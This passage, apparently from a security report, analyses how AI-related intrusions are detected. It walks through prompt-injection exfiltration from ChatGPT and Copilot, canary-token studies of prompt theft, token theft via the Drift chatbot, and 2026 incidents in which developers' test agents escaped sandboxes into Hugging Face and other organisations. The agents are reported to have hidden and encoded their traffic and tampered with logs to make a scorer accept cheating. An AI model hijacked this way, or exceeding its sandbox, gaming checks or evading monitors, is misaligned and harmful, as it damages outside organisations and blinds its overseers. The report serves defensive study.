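Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September, and Radware published its account on 18 September. The fix stopped ChatGPT from attaching data to web addresses, but data could still leak another way. In January 2026 Radware described a successor called ZombieAgent, in which the attacker supplied a ready-made list of addresses, one for each letter and digit, and the agent opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. OpenAI had closed this route in December 2025. The customer would have seen no more of this attack than of the first, but dozens of requests to nearly identical addresses would have stood out in OpenAI's own records.

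No theft by this method is publicly known outside Radware's tests, but thefts could have gone unnoticed because victims would have had almost no evidence to search. The best remaining evidence on the customer's side is the email itself, which stays in the mailbox unless someone deletes it. A company that suspects such an attack can search its mail for hidden text.

### EchoLeak

Three months earlier, in June 2025, the security company Aim Security published a similar attack, EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email, files and chats. The public vulnerability catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Here too, the attacker sent an email with instructions for the assistant, and the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question later. While searching for relevant material, Copilot found the attacker's email and followed the instructions.

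The data left by a different route, through an image in Copilot's answer. The image's web address contained the stolen text, and because browsers load images automatically, the user's browser sent the request without a click. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by letting Copilot's page load images only from a list of approved addresses. But the list included an address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that would fetch any other web address given to it. The browser sent the request to Teams, and the Teams server passed it on to the attacker.

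This last request did cross the customer's network. A proxy without decryption would have logged a connection to Microsoft Teams, which many office computers make all day. With decryption, it could have logged the full address, including the attacker's server and the stolen text. A rule that checked requests to Microsoft for outside addresses might have caught it, although Teams also fetches outside pages to show link previews. Many companies would not have decrypted the request, because Microsoft advises customers to exempt much of its traffic from inspection.

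Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before publication. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and no theft is known outside the researchers' tests. Microsoft could judge this better than any customer because it ran both Copilot and the Teams server that forwarded the data.

### What the providers' audit logs offer

Providers could remedy this by sharing their records, and the large ones do so to some extent. Microsoft's audit service, Purview, logs the user, the time, the application and the files or other items that Copilot drew on for each exchange. The log leaves out the text of the question and the answer, which investigators have to retrieve through a separate search tool.

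These records could have supported an investigation of EchoLeak. The entry might have listed an email from an unknown sender and a confidential document as sources for the same answer. The text of the answer, if the company had kept it, would have contained the image address with the stolen data. Copilot is meant to draw on many sources at once, so neither would have made a good alarm by itself, and an analyst would have needed another reason to check them.

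The entries were also incomplete for a time. In July 2025 the security specialist Zack Korman found that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving a record of having read it, if the user asked it not to link to the file. A hidden instruction could have had the same effect. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers export their conversations through a compliance interface similar to Anthropic's, and many pass the export to an archive or a DLP product. Personal accounts have no such interface. An export that held only the question and the finished report would have missed ShadowLeak, because the theft took place while the agent was working. The log would have had to include the full address of every page the agent opened. An analyst could then have decoded the Base64 text in seconds. A company can find out whether its export includes these addresses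 by having the agent open a harmless address on the company's own server and checking the log for it.

Companies that call a model directly through a provider's API often get less, typically the number of requests, the model and the cost. Even a perfect log of this kind records only what the customer's account did, so it would not show an intruder copying the customer's requests inside the provider's systems. If the customer has also asked the provider to keep no prompts, there may be no content left to investigate.

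### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Dragos studied the problem from outside, without access to anyone's logs. HD Moore, its chief research officer, wanted to know what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. A prompt often passes through several companies. An application may send it to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards it to the cheapest or most suitable provider, sometimes through resellers. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but Hackaday (2026) notes that each company can read it as plain text.

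Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are decoys, such as fake passwords or private links, that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026, with canaries that included unique web addresses, passwords for remote login, names of private code repositories and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action. Dragos sent each secret only once, to one provider, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that prompt. Dragos could then look up the model, router and privacy setting involved.

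Dragos also tried to map the route of each prompt, as KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Dragos made some requests slightly faulty to trigger errors. When a router receives an error from the next company in the chain, it wraps that error in its own message, and the layers show which companies handled the request. Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

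### Thieves at three providers

The most serious finding was that attackers had stolen prompts from three hosting companies, which run models on their own machines for other firms. According to KBY Technologies, none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July.

In the largest case, the attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They took every request sent in those periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests on entry to the provider's systems, since a rejected request never gets any further. This is an interpretation, and no provider has publicly confirmed it. If it is right, a customer's privacy setting could not have helped, because the attackers copied the requests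 before the provider applied the setting. At the other two providers, some of the stolen prompts carried the Zero Data Retention flag, which tells a provider not to store them.

The attackers used the keys tens of thousands of times, in some cases starting within hours. They listed the accounts' stored files and searched for more passwords. They also tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models and to create new users, which would have kept their access after Dragos cancelled the keys. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, because secrets sent to each turned up on the same rented server. From 1 November, this attacker also used ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing and breaking into systems, but only to check that keys it already held still worked.

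Dragos's prompts contained nothing of value, but the providers processed them alongside those of paying customers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' prompts too. The customers' own tools could not have detected this, because the copying happened after the requests reached the provider. If a customer had put a real AWS key in a prompt, the first sign of the theft might have been an entry in Amazon's logs when the thief tried the key.

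### Careless handling and ignored settings

Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI services offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and read customers' prompts, including any secrets in them. Cybernews stresses that they needed no vulnerability, because logging was a standard function of the marketplace. To find out which sellers were responsible, Dragos sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checked which copies led to someone using the secrets, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. In one case, someone with a Mac on a home connection in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand.

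A third group of alarms led to a Chinese AI laboratory that Moore's post did not name. He later told Reuters that it was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. Between July and October, a system at the laboratory opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For prompts marked as no data collection or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds, so the setting had no apparent effect. The system also opened links from prompts sent through an American company that resold MiniMax's models, but not from prompts sent to companies that ran the models on their own machines, which points to MiniMax's cloud as the source.

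MiniMax answered that its security system had collected links from prompts and opened some of them to check for threats, which would account for most of the alarms. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links, and that the activity had stopped. Opening links to look for malware is a common security practice, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to store nothing.

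One incident is harder to interpret. Someone posted a secret link from one of Dragos's prompts in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. But a stored copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax admits that it stored links. The people in the chat could also have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* points out that MiniMax's statement did not address the incident. The statement also did not address attempts to download private code named in prompts, which Dragos noticed after the link-opening stopped on 22 October. It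 is unclear who made those attempts or whether they succeeded.

Dragos distinguished a break-in from careless handling mainly by what people did with the secrets. Someone who tests two hundred cloud keys, hunts for more passwords and creates hidden users looks like an intruder, while a system that opens links on a schedule and never tries a password looks like a scanner. This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because a dishonest employee at a hosting company could have copied incoming requests and used the keys in the same way. That explanation fits less well where one person held secrets from two separate companies.

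### Why a canary's alarm means something

Canaries largely avoid the semantic gap between unusual and hostile behaviour, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a key that opens an empty account and appears in a single prompt. The false positive rate is therefore close to zero, so a canary's alarms are worth investigating even if it misses most thefts.

For the mail-order company's support agent, the anomaly detector was right in only about one alarm in a thousand. Suppose that, with the same one hijacked run in 100,000, a canary catches only 5% of the hijacked runs but gives a false alarm in one run in ten million. Then

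precision = (0.00001 × 0.05) / (0.00001 × 0.05 + 0.99999 × 0.0000001) ≈ 0.83

and five alarms in six are real. The figures are only illustrative, but as in Axelsson's calculation, the false positive rate matters far more than recall.

The kind of decoy affects the false positive rate. MiniMax's scanner shows that software may open a link without anyone reading the prompt, and mail filters and chat programs do the same to check links or show previews. An agent with a browsing tool might also open a planted link. An AWS key is better evidence because somebody has to recognise it as a key and try it at Amazon. Even then, the alarm proves only that the secret got out. Further evidence, such as the attempts to create new users, was needed to show what the person intended.

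### What canaries miss

Canaries only sample the traffic. In the late October thefts the attackers copied everything, so a single decoy sent at the right time would have revealed them. A more selective thief is harder to catch. If a thief copies a share s of all prompts and tries a share u of the secrets in them, the chance that at least one of n canaries raises an alarm is

1 − (1 − s × u)ⁿ

If a thief copies 1% of the prompts and tries one in ten of the secrets in them, a thousand canaries give a 63% chance of an alarm, and about three thousand give a 95% chance. Two million prompts were therefore enough to detect fairly rare thefts across many providers, but a company that plants ten canaries and gets no alarm has learned very little. A thief who wants only contracts or medical records, and never tries a key, would not set off a credential canary.

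The alarm also comes only after the data has leaked. Dragos saw some of the AWS keys in use within hours, while the visitor from MiniMax's side, connecting from Singapore, usually opened links two or three days after the prompt. Cybernews mentions links opened months later. By then the thief may have read thousands of real prompts. The company can still replace its passwords and change providers, but it cannot get the data back.

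An alarm also doesn't necessarily show where the leak is. Dragos sent each secret to one provider, but that provider may have passed it on to others without saying so. Atlas Cloud, an American service that resold MiniMax's models, appeared in the affected routes even though the links were opened only after the prompts had reached MiniMax. Dragos needed more tests to narrow down the source, including the faulty requests and the identical prompts sent through different sellers. A company with a few canaries would usually learn only that something had leaked somewhere behind the provider it pays.

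Despite these limits, the study led OpenRouter to remove three providers, which it has not named, and to withdraw 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) from its Zero Data Retention list, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter is adopting canary tests to check where its providers actually forward requests. A router is well placed to do this because it can continuously send decoys along all its routes, whereas each customer uses only a few. NVIDIA has proposed that companies also put canary tokens in their AI model files to detect theft that ordinary network monitoring misses.

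A company could also plant canaries in the mailboxes and databases its agents read. These decoys would have to raise an alarm when someone uses them rather than when someone reads them, because an agent that summarises a mailbox will read everything in it. A fake AWS key in an old email could catch a thief who steals credentials and tries them. It would not have caught ShadowLeak as Radware demonstrated it, because the agent took only an employee's name and address, which an attacker can use without logging in anywhere.

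## Stolen tokens of an AI chat service: the Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 intruders copied records from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, an online service where businesses keep data about their customers. They got in with OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat service that the companies had connected to Salesforce. The thefts took place outside the companies' networks, as ShadowLeak did. The important difference is that Salesforce can record each query for its customers, so there was a log the companies could have used to detect the intruders.

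### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

Drift puts a chat window on a company's website and exchanges visitors' details with the company's Salesforce account so that sales or support staff can follow up. This requires standing access to Salesforce, so each customer had approved a token for Drift. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held all of these tokens.

The intrusion started at Salesloft months before any customer lost data. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which reports the findings of the security firm Mandiant, says the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code from it, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included refresh tokens, which a program can use to get new access tokens when the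 old ones expire.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Later accounts sometimes omit "potentially", but neither Google nor Salesloft has said how many companies lost data. The affected companies included Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which sell some of the best-known proxies and firewalls, so a lack of perimeter tools is very unlikely to explain the thefts.

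At first, Salesloft said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruders had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the service as possibly stolen.

### Five days in Cloudflare's account

The most detailed account comes from Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that had used Drift on its website. Its log of the intrusion, in UTC, runs as follows:

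1. On 12 August at 22:14, the intruders logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential, from an address in Amazon's cloud. One second later they requested a list of all the types of record in the account.
2. On 13 August at 19:33, they looked up the structure of the "cases", Salesforce's name for support tickets, and ran a broad query on them. It returned one of the first large amounts of data.
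3. On 14 August, over about eleven hours, they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff pass cases to each other, and checked that this was a live account and not a test copy. They also looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow.
4. On 16 August at 19:28, after almost two days of silence, they counted the cases again.
5. On 17 August at 11:11, they logged in from a new address at the hosting company DigitalOcean and started a bulk export, a background job for moving large sets of records. It ran for 3 minutes and 22 seconds and took the text of the support cases, without attachments. The intruders deleted the job 24 seconds after it finished.

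The deletion removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting jobs had not affected the logs.

The queries were ordinary. "SELECT COUNT() FROM Case" returns the number of support cases, and any reporting tool might run it. The intruders mostly wanted what was in the free text. According to Larsen and colleagues, they searched the stolen data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Much of this search happened after the export, on machines that no victim could monitor. Support tickets are likely to contain such credentials because people paste logs and settings into them when something breaks. Cloudflare searched the text stolen from it and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected to them.

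Cloudflare's log shows that on 9 August, before the first login, someone at the same Amazon address tried to verify a Cloudflare token with TruffleHog, a program that searches for secrets and can test whether they work. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. But the attempt suggests that the intruders tested the secrets they found, so a decoy key in a support ticket would have had a fair chance of raising an alarm after the ticket was stolen.

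### Who noticed

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft said in its first notice that it had detected a security issue that day, but did not explain how. SlashID, a security vendor, suspected that Google's security staff had noticed the attempts on Gmail first. This is a guess, but it fits the customers' accounts. Cloudflare had no indication that the revocation concerned it until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the bulk export. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, says it learned of the problem the same day.

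By then, revoking the tokens could only prevent further theft. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, and reporters linked the attack to data from the Drift thefts, according to IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026). Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that the stolen records seem to have contained other keys and tokens, which remain valid until each customer replaces them.

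### Why firewalls and EDR had nothing to record

Drift normally calls Salesforce's servers from its own servers in Amazon's cloud. During the thefts, the intruders used Drift's tokens to call Salesforce's servers from rented machines. Neither route passes through the customer's network or computers, so the customer's own tools had nothing to inspect. Only Salesforce received the intruders' requests, which carried valid credentials and appeared to come from an approved application.

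That leaves Salesforce's own logs, which a company can feed into a cloud access broker or behaviour analytics. Alarms on these logs usually concern sign-ins. *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that sign-in monitoring barely registers access through a trusted integration. SlashID goes further and writes that valid tokens typically create no new login events. Cloudflare's timeline contradicts this by listing four logins with the stolen credential. Those entries contained no failed password, unfamiliar phone or missed second factor, which are what sign-in rules look for.

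### A behaviour profile for a chat service

Behaviour analytics could still have compared the Drift account's activity with its own past. Working hours and login habits would have helped little, as with the mail-order company's support agent. Volume is also a poor guide, because an integration that synchronises two databases may read thousands of records on an ordinary night. A threshold low enough to catch a thief could trigger an alert whenever the sales team imports a list of contacts.

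But the theft did differ from Drift's own traffic in several ways, and some of the differences appeared days before the bulk export.

| | Drift's own traffic | The theft at Cloudflare | When it became visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | A list that Salesloft publishes | One address at Amazon, later one at DigitalOcean | At the first login, four and a half days before the bulk export |
| Client name | Unpublished, presumably stable | Names of scripts and command-line tools | Cloudflare gives no times |
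| Query types | Unpublished, presumably a limited set | Lists of record types, counts, request limits | One second after the first login |
| Export size | Unpublished | The text of the support cases in one job | When the job started |
| Deleted jobs | Presumably rare | The export job | After the data had gone |

An alarm on export size, the most obvious signal, would have been nearly useless for preventing this theft. If it had gone off at the start of the export job, an analyst would have had just over three minutes to read it, decide that the chat service was compromised and disconnect it. If Salesforce's logs reached the analytics software once an hour, the job would probably have finished before the software received them. A program could revoke the token automatically, but it would also disconnect the website's chat whenever Drift had an unusually large synchronisation to do. An alarm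 on the job's deletion would have come later still, but Cloudflare would have learned of the theft six days before its suppliers reported it.

A client name is the text with which a program identifies itself in a web request. One of the names in this campaign, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", roughly describes what the thieves were doing, which was fetching data from multiple Salesforce organizations. Others, such as "python-requests/2.32.4", belong to a standard programming library that thousands of harmless scripts use, so they stand out only if the profile includes the name that Drift normally sends. The caller can send any name, so this signal works best against thieves who don't copy Drift's.

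The query types are more promising, because a chat integration should need the same few kinds of record every day. A request for every type of record in the account, followed by a check of the request limits, looks like someone exploring the account. A new version of Drift could also make such a request, which is the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described. The number of alarms might still be manageable. A company with 50 integrations that each change their queries once a month would get fewer than two such alarms a day.

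The source address would have been the best signal if the profile listed exact addresses. Drift ran in Amazon's cloud, and so did the machine that the intruders used for their first three logins at Cloudflare, so a profile of only the hosting company or country might have shown nothing odd. Elsewhere the intruders used Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Of the 20 addresses that Google published, 18 belonged to Tor, and a simple rule against it would have caught those without any profile.

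If Cloudflare had profiled the Drift account's addresses and an alarm had gone off at 22:14 on 12 August, security staff would have had 21 hours before the first large response and more than four days before the bulk export. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, organisations took 2.5 days on average to replace compromised developer credentials. At that pace the intruders would have lost access on 15 August, after the first query on the cases but before the bulk export. This is only a rough comparison, because the survey covers a different kind of credential.

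Such alarms would also be mostly false. If a company has 100 integrations, each vendor changes its servers without warning once a year, and a theft occurs every two years, about one alarm in 200 is real. That is poor by Axelsson's standard, but there would be only about two alarms a week, and an analyst could settle many of them by checking the vendor's list of addresses. A baseline for this one integration would therefore probably have flagged the theft in time to stop most of it. This is uncertain because it is easy to choose the right signal a year later, and nobody has published a test of such a baseline on the victims' logs.

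### The customer whose token didn't work

Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift, and the intruders had a token for its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that their attempts failed because the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses. The case resembles a controlled experiment, since the intruders and the kind of token were the same as in the successful thefts but the setting was different.

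The rule worked because programs connect from more predictable addresses than people do. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) argues that a program that presents tokens usually connects from a fairly fixed range, which makes unusual access easier to detect. It also says that Salesloft's ranges were available before the attack. Varonis, another security vendor, implied that they weren't when it wrote that the attack would have been harder if Salesloft had provided its range. Okta's account is more convincing, since Okta had a working rule in place. But Okta also describes the configuration as a significant effort and complains that many online services don't offer such a setting.

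Okta found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the Drift compromise, because the control had blocked them without triggering an alert. A valid token used from an unapproved address is strong evidence of theft. An alert at Okta might have warned Salesloft's other customers, depending on when the attempts took place.

An address rule might well have missed the queries if the intruders had sent them from Drift's own cloud environment, which they had already entered, because the source address would have been correct. Okta also recommends a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties each token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. An intruder who controls the vendor's servers might still be able to use the key there, and then only the queries would look different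 from normal traffic.

### Was the AI incidental?

One could fairly call this ordinary token theft from a company that happened to sell a chatbot. Nobody has reported an injected instruction or a hijacked model. The intruders didn't need Drift's language model, and the stolen tokens would have worked just as well if Drift had been a calendar app. Salesloft told customers at the time that its products called AI agents were unaffected.

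A theft in June 2026 supports the objection. Klue is a market intelligence platform that gives its customers' sales teams information about competitors. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes how intruders entered Klue's systems with a forgotten credential from an abandoned prototype and added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. McCabe and Feminella (2026) report in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* that the queries that followed lasted roughly 24 hours, with almost a thousand in 15 minutes at one victim. They note that companies typically monitor integration accounts far less closely than employees' accounts. The source addresses and client names again differed from the integration's own, but a company that took 2.5 days to respond would have lost everything the intruders wanted.

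The closest case in 2026 that did involve an AI product is the breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's AI office tool with a work account and approved "Allow All" permissions, according to Field Effect. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports Context.ai's statement that an intruder had probably stolen some of its users' tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. From there the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems and the settings of a limited number of customer projects, Trend Micro writes. As with Drift, a token taken from a supplier gave access to another company's data. But Vercel was not a business customer of Context.ai, so its security staff may not have known there was an integration to profile. Without a published log like Cloudflare's,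 it is impossible to say what a baseline would have flagged.

"Allow All" points to one way AI integrations do matter. An assistant meant to answer any question about a company's work needs to read a great deal of it, and users have an incentive to grant access once and forget about it. A stolen token then gives access to correspondence and documents as well as a list of contacts. AI integrations differ from other integrations in degree. Klue's customers had connected it to Slack, Google Drive and SharePoint as well as Salesforce, and it caused much the same trouble.

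Many agents now let the model write its own database queries, and the variety of those queries is a more specific problem, though it seems to have played no part in the Drift thefts. Such an agent may well start by listing the record types and looking up their structure to learn what it can query. At Cloudflare, those same requests would have been the earliest sign of an intruder, apart from the address.

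Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) identifies a rise in failed requests as one of the most useful clues. The intruders had asked for tables that were too large, left out required filters or lacked permission to read what they requested. A conventional integration should rarely make these errors, because its programmers tested its queries in advance, but a language model writing queries for an unfamiliar database makes them regularly and then tries again. A profile that treats an AI agent's failed requests as normal will therefore treat a thief's as normal too.

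The source address doesn't depend on the queries a model writes, so it should remain useful for agents that run on a company's own servers. It is less useful when an AI provider hosts agents for thousands of customers behind the same addresses. A thief could steal a token from one customer's agent and use it from his own account with the same provider. Salesforce would then receive a valid token from an approved address, with improvised queries like those the real agent normally sends.

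## AI laboratories' agents inside other organisations in 2026: who noticed

Cloudflare heard about the Drift theft from its suppliers, six days after the bulk export. In 2026, AI developers similarly told several organisations about intrusions by the developers' own agents. The developers had been training these agents or testing their abilities when some went beyond their test environments and reached the systems of real organisations. No attacker had hijacked the agents, but the developers faced much the same problem as a company with a hijacked agent, because they had to pick out the intrusions from a large volume of approved work.

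### Two days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not identify who was responsible, because the company did not yet know that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents first read confidential data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts their last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The security team had cut off network access by then, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of that timeline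 by the IT company noze. The agents were therefore inside for at most 58 hours. Hugging Face's announcement gives no time for the first alarm, but it places the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, about two days after the first access.

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from the daily noise in the output of its security tools. The alarm was raised by a combination of signals from conventional tools. noze mentions software that analyses programs as they run, much as EDR does on office computers, and a SIEM, which collects logs from many tools in one place. This is good evidence that existing tools can detect at least some of what an attacking AI agent does. It is less clear how much the language model contributed, since Hugging Face does not compare the model's ranking of the signals with how analysts would have judged them unaided.

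The tools recorded the attack well before anyone understood it. According to noze, alerts fired during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while it was running. Hugging Face, however, says it detected the attack by correlating signals. Both accounts can be right if the team connected the alerts only near the end, shortly before it cut the connection. The repairs Hugging Face lists include a change to alert a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, so the weekend probably delayed its response.

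That time mattered because the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator rights on several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as one system. By midnight on Sunday they had carried out about 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovered, some of which took place outside its systems. The agents were looking for the solutions to their own test, and Hugging Face confirmed that they accessed five datasets containing such solutions.

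Hugging Face's tools had plenty to record because the agents ran their own code on its servers, took over privileged accounts and moved from one cluster to another. EDR products look for this kind of behaviour. The Drift theft involved none of it, since the thieves used valid tokens and made permitted queries.

An earlier episode on Hugging Face's platform was closer to the Drift case. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository and a small web application. In Hugging Face's logs, this activity would have looked like customers using their accounts. Hugging Face's announcement mentions no alarm about it, and OpenAI described it in its report 92 days after it happened. OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to the July break-in.

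Even in July, some of the records were of little use at first. The agents passed commands and results through public websites, as the SesameOp intruders did through OpenAI, and noze points out that such sites are too reputable to trigger the usual alarms. The agents also encoded what they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. Flow metadata was useful later, however. The agents had read an internal database, and Hugging Face used its network flow logs to rule out that they had copied it in bulk.

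### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI was better placed to notice than Hugging Face, because the agents ran on OpenAI's machines and it had records of their reasoning as well as their actions. But it did not connect the agents with the break-in until 20 July, nine days after the first access, and it needed Hugging Face's help to do so.

The earliest warning that OpenAI reports came in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a service meant for distributing software, and agents reaching the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still had not understood that the agents had built a message board.

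On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network for a way in. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. They also recognised that the agents were using the software service to leave each other messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

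A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service. An alert on 5 July led responders to signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the company that develops the software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI lists no further alert until 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. That alert was about unusual activity by accounts inside OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in.

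Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigators also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If they had already found it when OpenAI contacted them, the two companies might have established OpenAI's responsibility sooner by comparing their findings more closely. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

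The approved test probably explains much of the delay. A theft at the mail-order company would be hard to notice because it resembles routine work, whereas at OpenAI the approved work itself resembled an attack. A port sweep from an accountant's computer is alarming, but in a hacking test it is close to what the agent is supposed to do. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue, but tracing the alert to an approved test probably made a correct alarm look like a false one. Traffic to Hugging Face would not have seemed strange either, since OpenAI was a customer.

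Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The dates support Axios' account of 27 June. On 5 July, however, OpenAI did act by repairing the software, but it now appears to have paid too little attention to the agents that had broken into it.

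METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers six days of work there. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between 7 and 13 July, and that agents tried to tamper with logs to make the test's scorer accept cheating. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. The agents had not destroyed the records, which were available throughout the attack, but the monitor that reads models' reasoning mainly covered the coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff, and research tests had received less attention.

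OpenAI has since extended that monitor and claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents were quite explicit about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its searches for such behaviour after learning what to look for, and it gives no false positive rate for the monitor.

A change in procedure may help more than the monitor. OpenAI's teams must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, approval of the test would not be enough to let the activity continue, at least if the monitor rated the alert that severe.

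### Anthropic's search through old tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the production systems of three outside organisations. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) writes that the disclosure followed a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The models had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulated exercise.

CAPSS does not give the dates of the individual intrusions or of when Anthropic told the organisations. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), traces the tests back to April. If the earliest intrusion happened that month, the public learned of it at least 91 days later, although Anthropic may have told the organisation sooner.

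Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about two in 100,000, assuming each incident was a single run, which happens to be the share of attack records in Axelsson's example. A detector with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 1,410 benign runs as well as the three incidents. That many live alarms would soon exhaust the people on call. In a later review, a small team could read 1,400 transcripts over a few weeks, or use another model to narrow them down first.

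A developer who reviews past tests can therefore use a much cruder detector than one who wants to interrupt a test, but the intrusion is long over by the time the review starts. The developer also has the transcript, which can show that a model was working on a test and believed its target was fictional, while the target's log shows only the requests that arrived.

### The Indian organisations that heard from developers

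The victims' monitoring looks worst in an October 2026 advisory from CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that AI developers had voluntarily told the agency about agents that reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations had detected the access. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) adds that every case came to light only when the developer disclosed it after an internal review.

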